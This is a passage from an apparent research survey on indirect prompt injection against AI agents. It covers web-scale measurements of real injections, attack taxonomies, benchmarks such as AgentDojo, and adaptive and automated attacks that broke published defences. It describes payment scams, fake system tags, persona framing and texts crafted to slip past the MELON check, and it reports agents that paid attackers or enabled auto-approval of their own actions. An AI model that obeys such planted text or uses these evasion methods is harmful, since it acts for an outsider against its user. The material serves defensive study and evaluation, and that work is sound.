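The best evidence of real attacks comes from searches of the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. It found roughly one injection per 100,000 web addresses. Most of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The 12,075 real injections came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the scan. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387.

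Very few of these injections look like the work of thieves. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them by purpose, with some in more than one category:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material from AI systems | 4,093 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Overriding the model for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
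| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

The most common wording is a request for random numbers. The disruptive category also contains 157 injections with destructive commands, such as deleting a database. More than three quarters of all injections were in content from the sites' own operators, many of whom apparently just want automated visitors to leave.

The injections seldom work. In 5,200 tests, 13 models were asked to summarise web pages that contained them. Smaller models that received pages as plain text followed the injected instructions most often, in 8% of tests. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Summarising is an easy test, though, because the model has no tools to misuse.

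Google also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge intent, and finished with human review. Its April 2026 report described pranks, attempts to improve a business's standing in AI answers, and pages designed to keep AI agents away. Google found a few attempts to steal data, which were cruder than the rest. It also found some commands to delete a visitor's files, but thought they were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

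Google's figure of a 32% rise in malicious injections comes from this study. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use their own agents to reduce the cost. This forecast is plausible, but a comparison of two dates three months apart is weak evidence of a trend.

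The security company Forcepoint published a more worrying set of ten injections in the same week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one that contained a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and complete instructions for an agent with access to a payment account. That injection is hard to explain as a prank. Others were meant to delete files or obtain a secret access key. Still, Forcepoint describes the same short sequence for all ten, in which the attacker hides text in a page, an agent reads it, and the agent acts on it.

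Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools, but Khodayari and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about that inference. In their data, 54 templates account for 95% of all injections, including the many defensive ones, so site owners with no criminal purpose evidently reuse each other's wording too.

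The clearest case of criminal intent is a pair of websites aimed at AI agents, which the security company Zscaler reported in July 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*; SC Media, *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*). One site claimed to offer a Python library and used hidden keywords to rise in search results. Off-screen text gave AI agents step-by-step instructions to pay a "licence fee" in cryptocurrency. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the fee to a few dollars so that it would fall within agents' spending limits. The company also traced the attacker to a GitHub account with ten repositories connected to similar sites.

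Zscaler tested the page on an agent with a browser and a payment tool, and 4 of 26 models paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. This result isn't directly comparable to Khodayari and colleagues' 8%, which is a share of attempts rather than models, and Zscaler's agent had the means to do harm. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the fee on the site, so there is no evidence that a real victim's agent paid it.

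The payment scam involves only some of Brodt and colleagues' stages. Text on a page gets the agent to accept a false fee and pay it, with no sign of persistence, remote control or spread. The scam still uses more than one vector, since it enters through the page and acts through a payment tool. A month later, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents in this way. Such tools could make simple injections more common without adding stages to them.

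The injections found on the open web are much simpler than the best demonstrations, and mostly resemble the attacks of 2023. One reason may be that a thief doesn't need five stages if three are enough to get a payment. Another is that the scans look for familiar phrases, so they are poorly suited to finding more sophisticated attacks like EchoLeak, whose email read like ordinary advice to an employee. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their injections try to override the model's task directly, but a search for known phrases is less likely to catch attacks that avoid such language.

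The scans also cover only web pages, which are a listed entry point for just five of the 22 attacks with four or more stages. The rest mostly use email, calendars, code repositories, workplace messages or shared documents, many of which are not in any public archive. At least one real campaign went further than the web scans would suggest. The malicious skills that Snyk documented achieved full persistence by poisoning agents' memory files.

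An attack like ShadowLeak might leave no trace on the victim's side, and outsiders can't search private mailboxes for evidence. The companies that run the assistants are better placed to detect such attacks, because their servers process the injected text and send out the stolen data. So far, they have published little more than statements like Microsoft's about EchoLeak, which did not explain how Microsoft had looked for earlier attacks.

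## How the attacks are classified

Brodt and colleagues sort attacks by stage, but there are other ways to sort them. Most classification schemes use some of these six properties, or axes:

- placement: whether the injection is direct or indirect
- channel: the route the text takes, such as an email, a web page or stored memory
- construction: how the attacker builds the text, apart from what it requests and how it arrives
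- goal: what the attacker wants, such as private data
- search method: how the attacker found the text, for example by writing it or by running a program that tries thousands of variants
- stage: the job the text does in a longer attack

An attacker can change one feature of an attack, such as its goal, delivery channel or format, and leave the others alone. The same request to forward a contract can arrive by email or on a web page, and in plain English or in code. Two schemes that classify attacks by different features can therefore give the same attack unrelated names without disagreeing about any fact. Damianakis and Psounis examined 44 schemes with 1,488 categories in total. They found that 779 of the categories at least partly describe how an attack is constructed, while the other 709 describe something else, such as its goal or stage.

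### Official and industry schemes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards agency NIST, sets out a taxonomy of attacks on many kinds of machine learning, with a separate part for generative AI. The taxonomy is meant to give later standards and security guides a common language.

NIST sorts attacks on generative AI first by the attacker's goal, which may be to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, obtain private information or get around limits on misuse. It then sorts them by what the attacker needs to control, such as the training data, the model itself or a document that the model will read. Indirect injection requires only control of something the model reads, so outsiders can't use it against an application that reads nothing they can write to.

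The more detailed categories mix several axes. Under "injection hiding", NIST lists text in an invisible part of a page, an injection that sends the model to another page for further instructions, and a command encoded in Base64, which represents data as letters and digits. Hiding text concerns how the attack is delivered, sending the model to another page concerns its stages, and encoding concerns how it is constructed. NIST also defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user, but includes jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection.

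MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given point in an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS also contains case studies, including one of the 2024 attack on Slack AI, so it is well suited to recording what happened in an incident. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the ATLAS categories mix different ways of classifying attacks, including by delivery, goal, search method and stage.

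OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications ranks risks, which helps developers decide what to address first. Prompt injection is LLM01 in the August 2026 edition. Damianakis and Psounis report that this entry divides injections by how they arrive, how they spread and whether they are encoded. By their comparison, it doesn't cover social pressure, role-play or constraints on the model's response, so it would be a poor checklist for a red team deciding which texts to try.

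OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. It covers the risks of a whole application that can act, so it is more useful for deciding what an agent should be allowed to do than for comparing injected texts. Damianakis and Psounis left it out of their 44 schemes because it doesn't classify attack text.

### Research surveys

Wang and colleagues sort the 37 attack papers in their survey mainly by search method. In 23 papers, the researchers used what the survey calls heuristic methods. Sixteen of these relied on hand-written templates, three had a language model write the attack, and four used encodings or file layouts. In the other 14 papers, a program improved the attack step by step. Six of these programs used gradients, which show how a small change to the text would affect the model's output but require access to the model's internals. The other eight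 mutated or sampled texts and kept the ones that worked best.

The survey's main finding from this division is that developers still test defences mostly against hand-written templates. A defence can therefore look strong without having been tested against an optimised attack. The categories are less useful for describing individual attacks. "Manual template" covers everything from attacks on a translation tool to attacks on an agent's memory, and a hand-written attack in Base64 would fit two categories.

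The survey also records each attack's route, victim, goal and visibility. One route is the supply chain, which includes poisoned training data. NIST treats poisoned training data as a separate kind of attack, so they differ on what counts as prompt injection. Classifying attacks along a different axis wouldn't resolve this.

Mia and colleagues classify 116 jailbreaks, including some that arrive through tools, memory or other agents. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy. They sort attacks that don't require access to the model's internals by the part of the agent targeted, and the rest by how the attacker optimised the text. Two attacks on an agent's memory could therefore fall into different branches of the taxonomy because of how the attackers found the text, even if both had the same effect on the agent.

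### PIAtlas

Damianakis and Psounis designed their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, to classify attacks only by how they are constructed. They started by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply.

PIAtlas bases its classes of attack on six decisions that a model makes about a text. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, and recognises any instruction in it and ranks that instruction against its other instructions. It then weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in light of the situation, and chooses the form of its response. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and PIAtlas defines one class for each part.

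| Class | What the attacker changes | Examples | Number of techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Cancelling earlier instructions; adding a step to the user's task | 7 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | A fake system tag; a fake tool result | 5 |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | Encoding; another language; altered spelling | 8 |
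| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim to be the user's boss; a false emergency | 7 |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A new persona; a fictional world | 4 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A required opening; a ban on refusing | 3 |

The 34 techniques are divided into 131 sub-techniques, which are recognisable forms that a technique takes in real attacks. Each class corresponds to a kind of defence. For example, clearly marking untrusted text should help against structural spoofing, and decoding text before filtering it should help against obfuscation.

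The classes describe parts of a text, so one attack can belong to several. Which class applies depends on which part the words change. A claim of authority is structural spoofing if the attacker makes it with a system tag, and social engineering if it is in prose. Telling the model that it is a different character is scenario framing, but lying about one's own job is social engineering. Hiding text in an HTML comment counts as delivery rather than construction, because the model still receives ordinary text.

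Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic. The classes describe a model's behavior in simplified form, not its internal design. As evidence that six are enough, the researchers report that none of the 1,488 categories in earlier schemes required a seventh. This evidence is limited because they could assign any category that fitted no class to another axis.

PIAtlas would merge two of its classes if models read both parts of the text in one decision. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that models might do this. A single internal measure predicted attack success across a set that included both fake chat headers, which PIAtlas classes as structural spoofing, and prose claims to be the user, which it classes as social engineering. If other false claims of identity work the same way, part of the boundary between the two classes reflects how the attacker writes the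 claim more than how the model processes it.

### The corpus behind PIAtlas

To compare the taxonomy with existing attacks, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a collection called PICorpus. Removing exact duplicates reduced the 868,374 records to 444,498 distinct attack instructions. About 94% of these come from competitions and online games in which people try to trick a model, so the total is a poor guide to how many different kinds of attack exist. Some entries aren't attacks. In the two competitions with recorded results, 2.2% of distinct submissions achieved their goal.

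The researchers classified 8,663 records. Of these, 4,663 are templates from 13 benchmarks. A template is an attack with the specific request removed. The median template uses two classes and three techniques. About 77% of templates use one or two classes, and none uses more than five.

Instruction manipulation appears in 99.2% of the templates, partly because a plain command counts as one of its techniques. A typical template therefore combines a command with one other kind of construction. The figures also depend heavily on one benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), which supplies 43% of the templates. Its 2,000 templates pair just five wrappers with 400 tool names.

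The table shows how often each class appears in four common agent benchmarks. The last row covers a sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt their attacks to its defences.

| Source | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
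| ASB | 2,000 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100% | 94% | 8% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100% | 82% | 9% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMail-Inject | 4,000 | 99% | 76% | 69% | 67% | 4% | 12% |

These four benchmarks each test two to four of the six classes, if a class counts as tested when it appears in at least 5% of a benchmark's templates. Even that count is generous, because AgentDojo and AgentDyn together have only four obfuscation templates. None of the four benchmarks contains scenario framing. A developer whose defence does well on AgentDojo still has no evidence of how it handles attacks that give the agent a new persona.

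The competitors used obfuscation far more than the benchmarks do. Damianakis and Psounis attribute this to the live defences, which gave attackers a reason to disguise their text. That seems likely, but the competition also involved only one kind of application. Popular techniques aren't necessarily effective, since only 1.4% of the competition's distinct submissions succeeded.

These gaps differ from the one Wang and colleagues found. A benchmark could add thousands of optimised attacks and still test only two classes if the optimiser only improved fake tags, or it could cover all six classes with hand-written text and test no optimised attacks.

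Damianakis and Psounis also checked whether templates with the same construction resemble each other when the labels aren't used. They took a model that converts text into lists of numbers, instructed it to represent rhetorical strategy instead of topic, and grouped similar templates automatically. The groups' agreement with the PIAtlas labels was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grouping templates by benchmark scored 0.40, so the automatic groups captured some of how the templates are constructed.

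The wording of each benchmark still had a strong effect. When the researchers divided the templates into ten groups, two templates that used identical techniques but came from different benchmarks landed in the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. A careful reader can find the similarities that the labels describe, but this method mostly missed them across benchmarks.

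### One injection under every scheme

Suppose a letting agency has an AI assistant that reads and sends email. An outsider emails the agency about a leaking tap. Below the complaint, the sender adds text inside tags that mark it as a notice to the assistant. In it, the sender poses as the office manager and tells the assistant to forward the list of tenants to an outside address before summarising the day's email.

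| Scheme | Classification |
|---|---|
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection; the attacker controls something the model reads; the goal is to obtain private data from a connected resource |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, together with data theft |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | Prompt injection (LLM01); arrives indirectly, doesn't spread and isn't encoded |
| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications | A risk created by what the assistant can read and send, whatever the wording |
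| Wang and colleagues | Hand-written template; indirect; the victim is an agent; the goal is data leakage |
| Mia and colleagues | A jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy, such as a ban on sharing tenants' data |
| Brodt and colleagues | Initial access, privilege escalation and action on objective |
| PIAtlas | Instruction manipulation (the added step), structural spoofing (the tags) and social engineering (the claim to be the manager) |

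If the attacker removed the fake tags, only the PIAtlas classification would change. If the attacker instead changed only the request, asking the assistant to recommend a fraudulent plumber, the PIAtlas classification would stay the same, but the attacker's goal under NIST's scheme would change from obtaining private data to corrupting the assistant's output. A team that wants to know whether a defence recognises fake tags therefore needs PIAtlas, while a team deciding which data to protect needs a scheme that records goals.

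### Cases that fit badly

Multi-turn attacks are hard to classify because their effect comes partly from the order of the messages. NIST discusses Crescendo under automated red teaming, a search method, although people first carried out the attack by hand. PIAtlas labels each message separately and classifies the order of the messages as delivery. Damianakis and Psounis classify Crescendo as commitment, a social engineering technique in which agreeing to a small request leads to agreeing to a larger one.

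That works for Crescendo, but not for the chains of tool calls that Li and colleagues studied, such as the one that destroys a document through ordinary file requests. Each message is a plain command, so PIAtlas would classify each one only as instruction manipulation, and it has no category for the sequence that destroys the document. A red team that reported only classes would make this attack look like the simplest possible attack.

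Some image attacks contain no readable instruction, only small pixel changes that alter the model's behaviour but mean nothing to a person. Damianakis and Psounis exclude these, although they classify legible words in an image by what the words say. They also include meaningless strings of characters found by optimisation, usually as obfuscation. The same kind of optimisation can produce both the strings and the pixel changes. Excluding the pixel changes makes sense for a taxonomy of text, but it doesn't show that they work differently from the strings.

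NIST defines indirect injection by the attacker's control over what the model reads, so an altered image on a web page fits that category more easily. A developer whose agent looks at screenshots would have to test it against such images separately from any list of PIAtlas techniques.

False data can also do harm without containing a command, as in the fraudulent email about a supplier's new bank details. An assistant that repeats the details misleads the user even though it correctly treated the email as information. This case falls outside Damianakis and Psounis's definition because the model doesn't mistake the text for an instruction. However, NIST lists knowledge-base poisoning as an indirect injection technique. In that attack, someone plants documents in a retrieval store so that the model gives a chosen answer to a particular question.

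It seems better to count false data separately. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would stop every injection in the narrower sense, but it wouldn't stop a lie about a bank account. To catch the lie, the assistant would have to check the claim against a source it has reason to trust.

The false spam criteria that Liu and colleagues tested fall somewhere in between. They change the rules the model uses to choose a label without telling it which label to choose. PIAtlas's instruction manipulation category includes rules for carrying out a task, so the attack probably belongs there.

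### Reliability and damage

Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, assigned the PIAtlas labels and quoted the words that supported each one. The paper's first author then labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched well, scoring 0.97 out of 1 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. But the model and the first author chose exactly the same set of techniques for only 56% of the records, so conclusions about a single technique are less reliable than conclusions about classes.

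Only one person, who helped write the rules, labelled the sample. The scores therefore show that the model can apply the rules much as that person does, but not that other researchers would apply them the same way. The errors are unlikely to change the main result of comparing benchmarks with competitors. After Damianakis and Psounis corrected for the differences they found, the share of competition templates with obfuscation fell from 69% to 63%, still far above the benchmarks' 5%.

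Even a perfectly reliable label doesn't show how much damage an attack can do. In a 2025 attack on GitHub Copilot, a plain instruction in a code comment made the assistant turn on automatic approval of its own actions, which allowed an attacker to run code on the user's computer. Both this attack and the harmless trick that makes a translation tool print "Oslo" are classified only as instruction manipulation.

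Damianakis and Psounis found the same pattern in 13 publicly disclosed attacks. None used more than three classes, and in many the cleverest part was the delivery. EchoLeak was dangerous because Copilot had access to company documents and a way to send data out, neither of which is part of the text that PIAtlas classifies.

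## What an attack success rate measures

PIAtlas describes how an attack is built, but not how often it works. To measure that, researchers test attacks in scenarios, each with a task from the user, a goal for the attacker and an automatic check of whether the agent has carried out the attacker's goal. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's appointments, while an attacker wants it to email a security code to an outside address. When the assistant finishes, a program searches the sent messages for that email.

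The attack success rate within k attempts, or ASR@k, is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds. This can be very different from the share of attempts that succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 0.2% of the submissions against one defended version of GPT-5 Mini worked. Because at least one submission worked, the scenario counts as broken, so the same result could be reported as 0.2% of attempts or 100% of scenarios.

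### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A developer who tried each scenario only once would expect to report a success rate of 1%.

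Scenarios also differ in difficulty, so putting the average p into this formula gives the wrong answer. The table compares two invented test sets with the same average.

| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario at 5.05% | Half at 10%, half at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |

In the mixed set, the easy half succeeds within a few attempts and the hard half takes many more. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) found this pattern in jailbreak data on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average success rate over all prompts rose much more slowly, roughly following −log(ASR@k) = a·k^(−b), where a and b depend on the model. The paper shows that this power law appears only if enough prompts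 have a very small p. Llama 3 8B had no such prompts, because all 159 worked within the available attempts, and its average success rate rose faster than the power law.

The hard scenarios are also difficult to measure. If p is 0.1%, all 100 attempts will fail about nine times in ten, and the scenario will then look unbreakable. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to estimate success after many attempts from a small sample, which matters for products that handle billions of interactions a day.

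Real attempts are not independent either. An attacker who sees why one text failed can write another that is more likely to succeed. Resending the same text to a model with its randomness turned off will usually give the same result. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models with that setting. Outside a test, a failed attempt may also alert someone who then blocks the attacker.

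Even the word "attempt" can be unclear. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that an automated attack on GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time, and in 30% of scenarios within four attempts. But if each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, four attempts can break at most 20% of scenarios, even if every success is in a different scenario. Unless the 5% is very roughly rounded, the two figures must count attempts differently. The attack also queries its target repeatedly while it refines a text, so four attempts may involve far more than four exchanges with the model.

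### How AgentDojo runs a test

Many studies of injection in agents use AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built from four simulated environments: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. A test runs as follows:

1. A researcher picks a user task and an attacker's goal, such as the appointments and the security code above.
2. The program loads invented emails, events and files, and puts the attack text into one that the agent will need to read. Each user task comes with a list of tool calls that solve it, which shows where the agent will look.
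3. The agent receives the user's request and calls tools until it finishes.
4. One function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Both can inspect what changed in the environment.

The checks are ordinary code because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. But when Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo for their contest, they found the checks sometimes failed, and had people rule on appeals.

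AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of scenarios in which the agent completes the user's task despite the attack, with no harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Combining them within each environment gave 629 scenarios, 240 of them in the office. The later version that Damianakis and Psounis used has 949 scenarios, 560 of them in the office. The office is the hardest environment to attack, and its share of the scenarios rose from 38% to 59%, so the same agent could get a different overall score on each version.

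In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best-performing agents, and 8% of the time when a separate detector screened for injections. Those figures are now out of date, since they describe models such as GPT-4o. More recently, Damianakis and Psounis found that AgentDojo's standard attack text worked in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and in 4 of 97 against Claude Haiku 5.5.

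Other benchmarks simulate different parts of an agent's work. InjecAgent, from 2024, gives the model a single poisoned tool result and records its response. This isolates the moment when the model reads the injection but leaves out the planning that led to the tool call. Agent Security Bench, also from 2024, adds a wide range of tools. WASP, from 2025, tests agents that use the web. The success rates originally published for all three are also out of date, because developers have since replaced the models tested.

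AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark, has longer tasks in which some outside text contains helpful instructions, according to *StepGuard* (2026). An agent that protected itself by ignoring every instruction in outside text would do badly on these tasks.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static test uses attack texts written in advance, while an adaptive attacker changes the text to suit the target. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. Machine-learning researchers often mean an attacker who knows how the defence works, while security researchers mean one who learns from repeated attempts.

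Nasr and colleagues used both kinds of adaptation against twelve defences whose originally reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. Their attacks repeat a loop of proposing texts, scoring the results, selecting the best and updating the method. They ran the loop with gradients, reinforcement learning, a search led by a language model, and human contestants. For each defence, they chose the automated methods they thought most likely to work.

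The search was used to test most of the defences for agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new texts at a time after seeing earlier ones and their results, and another model scored each new text from 1 to 10. The search ran on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. The table compares the search's success rate with that of AgentDojo's standard text.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro: standard text | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: standard text | GPT-5 Mini: search |
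|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Looks for injections with a classifier | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Looks for injections with a classifier | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | Looks for injections with a classifier | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
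| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and compares its tool calls | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Defences that developers train into the model did no better. Attacks found through reinforcement learning broke StruQ and circuit breakers in every test. Meta SecAlign, the successor to SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search raised it to 96%.

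The results for GPT-5 Mini show the main weakness of static tests. The standard text never worked, even with no defence, so a developer could add any of these defences and report a success rate of 0% without having improved anything. The search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios. Its results suggest that some of the defences help a little, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting add no robustness. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, but separate runs vary a good deal, so this comparison needs repeating.

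The search had up to 800 tries and the standard text apparently had one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search usually took 13 to 46 queries to succeed for the first time, so its advantage there didn't depend on hundreds of attempts. A fairer comparison would give the standard text, or a set of fixed texts, as many tries as the search.

The search succeeded more often against MELON when it was given details of how the defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a request to summarise the tool results, and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any tool call from the first run. Without these details, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. With them, it produced texts that told the model to behave normally when summarising, and succeeded in 95%.

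People did even better in the contest, which had over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Hundreds of people have an advantage over one run of a search, but the best individual who tried all 29 also beat the search, succeeding in 75%.

A common objection is that such attackers have more access and more tries than real ones. The search had access to the detectors' confidence scores, and the reinforcement-learning attacker received the part of each paper that explained the defence. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much effort breaking them takes. They consider a defence insecure if a day of computing on ordinary hardware can break it.

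This is a good way to challenge a claim that a defence is robust, but the resulting percentages are a poor estimate of everyday risk. Damianakis and Psounis say the same about their own tests, because a real attacker rarely knows the details of the deployment and risks being caught with each failed attempt. However, an attacker can often open an account on the same product and practise there without alerting the victim. Access to the target still matters, because Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5.

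The twelve defences also don't include systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues skipped these because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are strong evidence against relying on static tests, but they don't show that every kind of defence fails.

### Technique coverage

An adaptive attacker can reach a high success rate by repeating one technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also measure technique coverage, the share of known construction techniques that an attacker uses successfully at least once against a given target. They calculate it separately for the classes, techniques and sub-techniques of PIAtlas.

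Coverage matters because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a target withstands the best attacker limited to class c. If C is the set of all classes and S is the set that a team tested, then

min over c in S of R_c ≥ min over c in C of R_c

Suppose a target withstands obfuscation in 90% of scenarios, social engineering in 80% and structural spoofing in 40%. A team that tests only obfuscation and social engineering would report a worst case of 80%, when the true figure is 40%. Testing another class can only lower the worst case or leave it unchanged.

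A more general attacker doesn't remove the problem. In the Google test of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the attacker limited to imitated turns broke more scenarios than the unrestricted one, which could also have imitated turns but evidently didn't do so often or well enough. Even testing every class separately may underestimate the risk, because real attacks usually combine classes, and a combination may work where each class fails alone.

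Defences can also rank differently by success rate than by coverage. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, a red-teaming system that counts each distinct combination of harm, attack method and environment as one vulnerability. PIGuard reduced the success rate more than MELON or Spotlighting did, but MELON removed 18.8% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 12.5% for PIGuard and 7.3% for Spotlighting. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

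A technique that works once adds as much to coverage as one that works a hundred times. Low coverage may mean that the target is robust, that the attacker is weak, or that the attacker never tried most techniques, so a team should also list the techniques it tried without success. Coverage also tends to grow with the number of successes, so comparisons are fair only if each attacker contributes the same number. Against Haiku 5.5, each attacker that Damianakis and Psounis tested broke only four to six scenarios, too few to support firm conclusions about variety.

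### What to report with a success rate

A success rate needs a stated budget, including what counts as one attempt, and a description of what the attacker knew. Hofer and colleagues separate access to the model (whether the attacker can read its internals or only send it text) from knowledge of the scenario (whether the attacker knows the user's exact task or only that the agent handles email). In their tests, attacks written for many tasks at once did at least as well as those written for a single task, so not knowing the exact task did little to hinder the attacker.

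Whether the agent completes the user's task also matters, because an agent that does nothing will never obey an attacker. A model can safely refuse a jailbreak, but He and colleagues point out that an agent facing an indirect injection has to ignore the planted text and still use the information around it. In the table above, PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 74% to 39%. Its low rate may therefore come partly from blocking harmless text.

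Some attacks fail only because the agent can't do what the attacker wants. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models followed the injection but failed at the attacker's task. A defence can also accidentally make the attacker's goal impossible. The Protect AI detector sometimes wrongly flagged the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it, so Nasr and colleagues left those goals out of the detector's results.

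To estimate the highest possible success rate, Damianakis and Psounis gave the attacker's goals to the target directly, as if the user had requested them, and counted those it achieved at least once in 50 runs. If the target can achieve 60 of 100 goals and an attack succeeds on 30, the success rate is 30% of all goals but 50% of the achievable ones. The estimate may be too low, because a target might refuse an open request for something harmful but comply when the request is disguised.

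For a multi-step attack, a single success rate also hides where the attack stopped. The attacker's goals in AgentDojo take between one and twenty steps, and an agent that completes nineteen of twenty gets the same result as one that ignored the injection. A more informative test would measure each part of

P(success) = P(reads the text) × P(obeys it, having read it) × P(finishes, having obeyed)

AgentDojo places the injected text where the agent should read it, so its results provide little evidence of how often an attacker could get text there. A success rate for attacks on memory would also have to account for whether the agent saves the instruction and whether a later session loads it.

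Suppose two agents always read the injection. One obeys it 10% of the time and finishes the attacker's task in 90% of those cases, while the other obeys 90% of the time but finishes in only 10% of those cases. Both have an attack success rate of 9%. If a developer upgrades the second agent to a more capable model that finishes 90% of the tasks it starts, the rate rises to 81%, even though the agent is no easier to fool.

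## Automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues used automated search to beat defences that had withstood fixed attack texts, and most automated red teaming now uses a similar loop. An attacker model receives a goal and proposes a text. A program puts the text where the target agent will read it and runs the agent. A judge, which can be ordinary code or another language model, reports whether the attack worked and sometimes why it failed. The attacker model then revises the text, and the loop repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

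The loop comes from two jailbreaking methods published in 2023. PAIR runs it as a conversation that includes the attacker model's earlier attempts and their results. TAP has the attacker model write several revisions of each text, which produces a tree, and drops the branches that the judge scores lowest. Researchers later adapted both methods to prompt injection.

PAIR and TAP retain nothing from one scenario to the next. Newer attackers differ mainly in what they start a scenario with, which may be a better search procedure, a written library of strategies or a model already trained to attack.

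### Search with a language model in the loop

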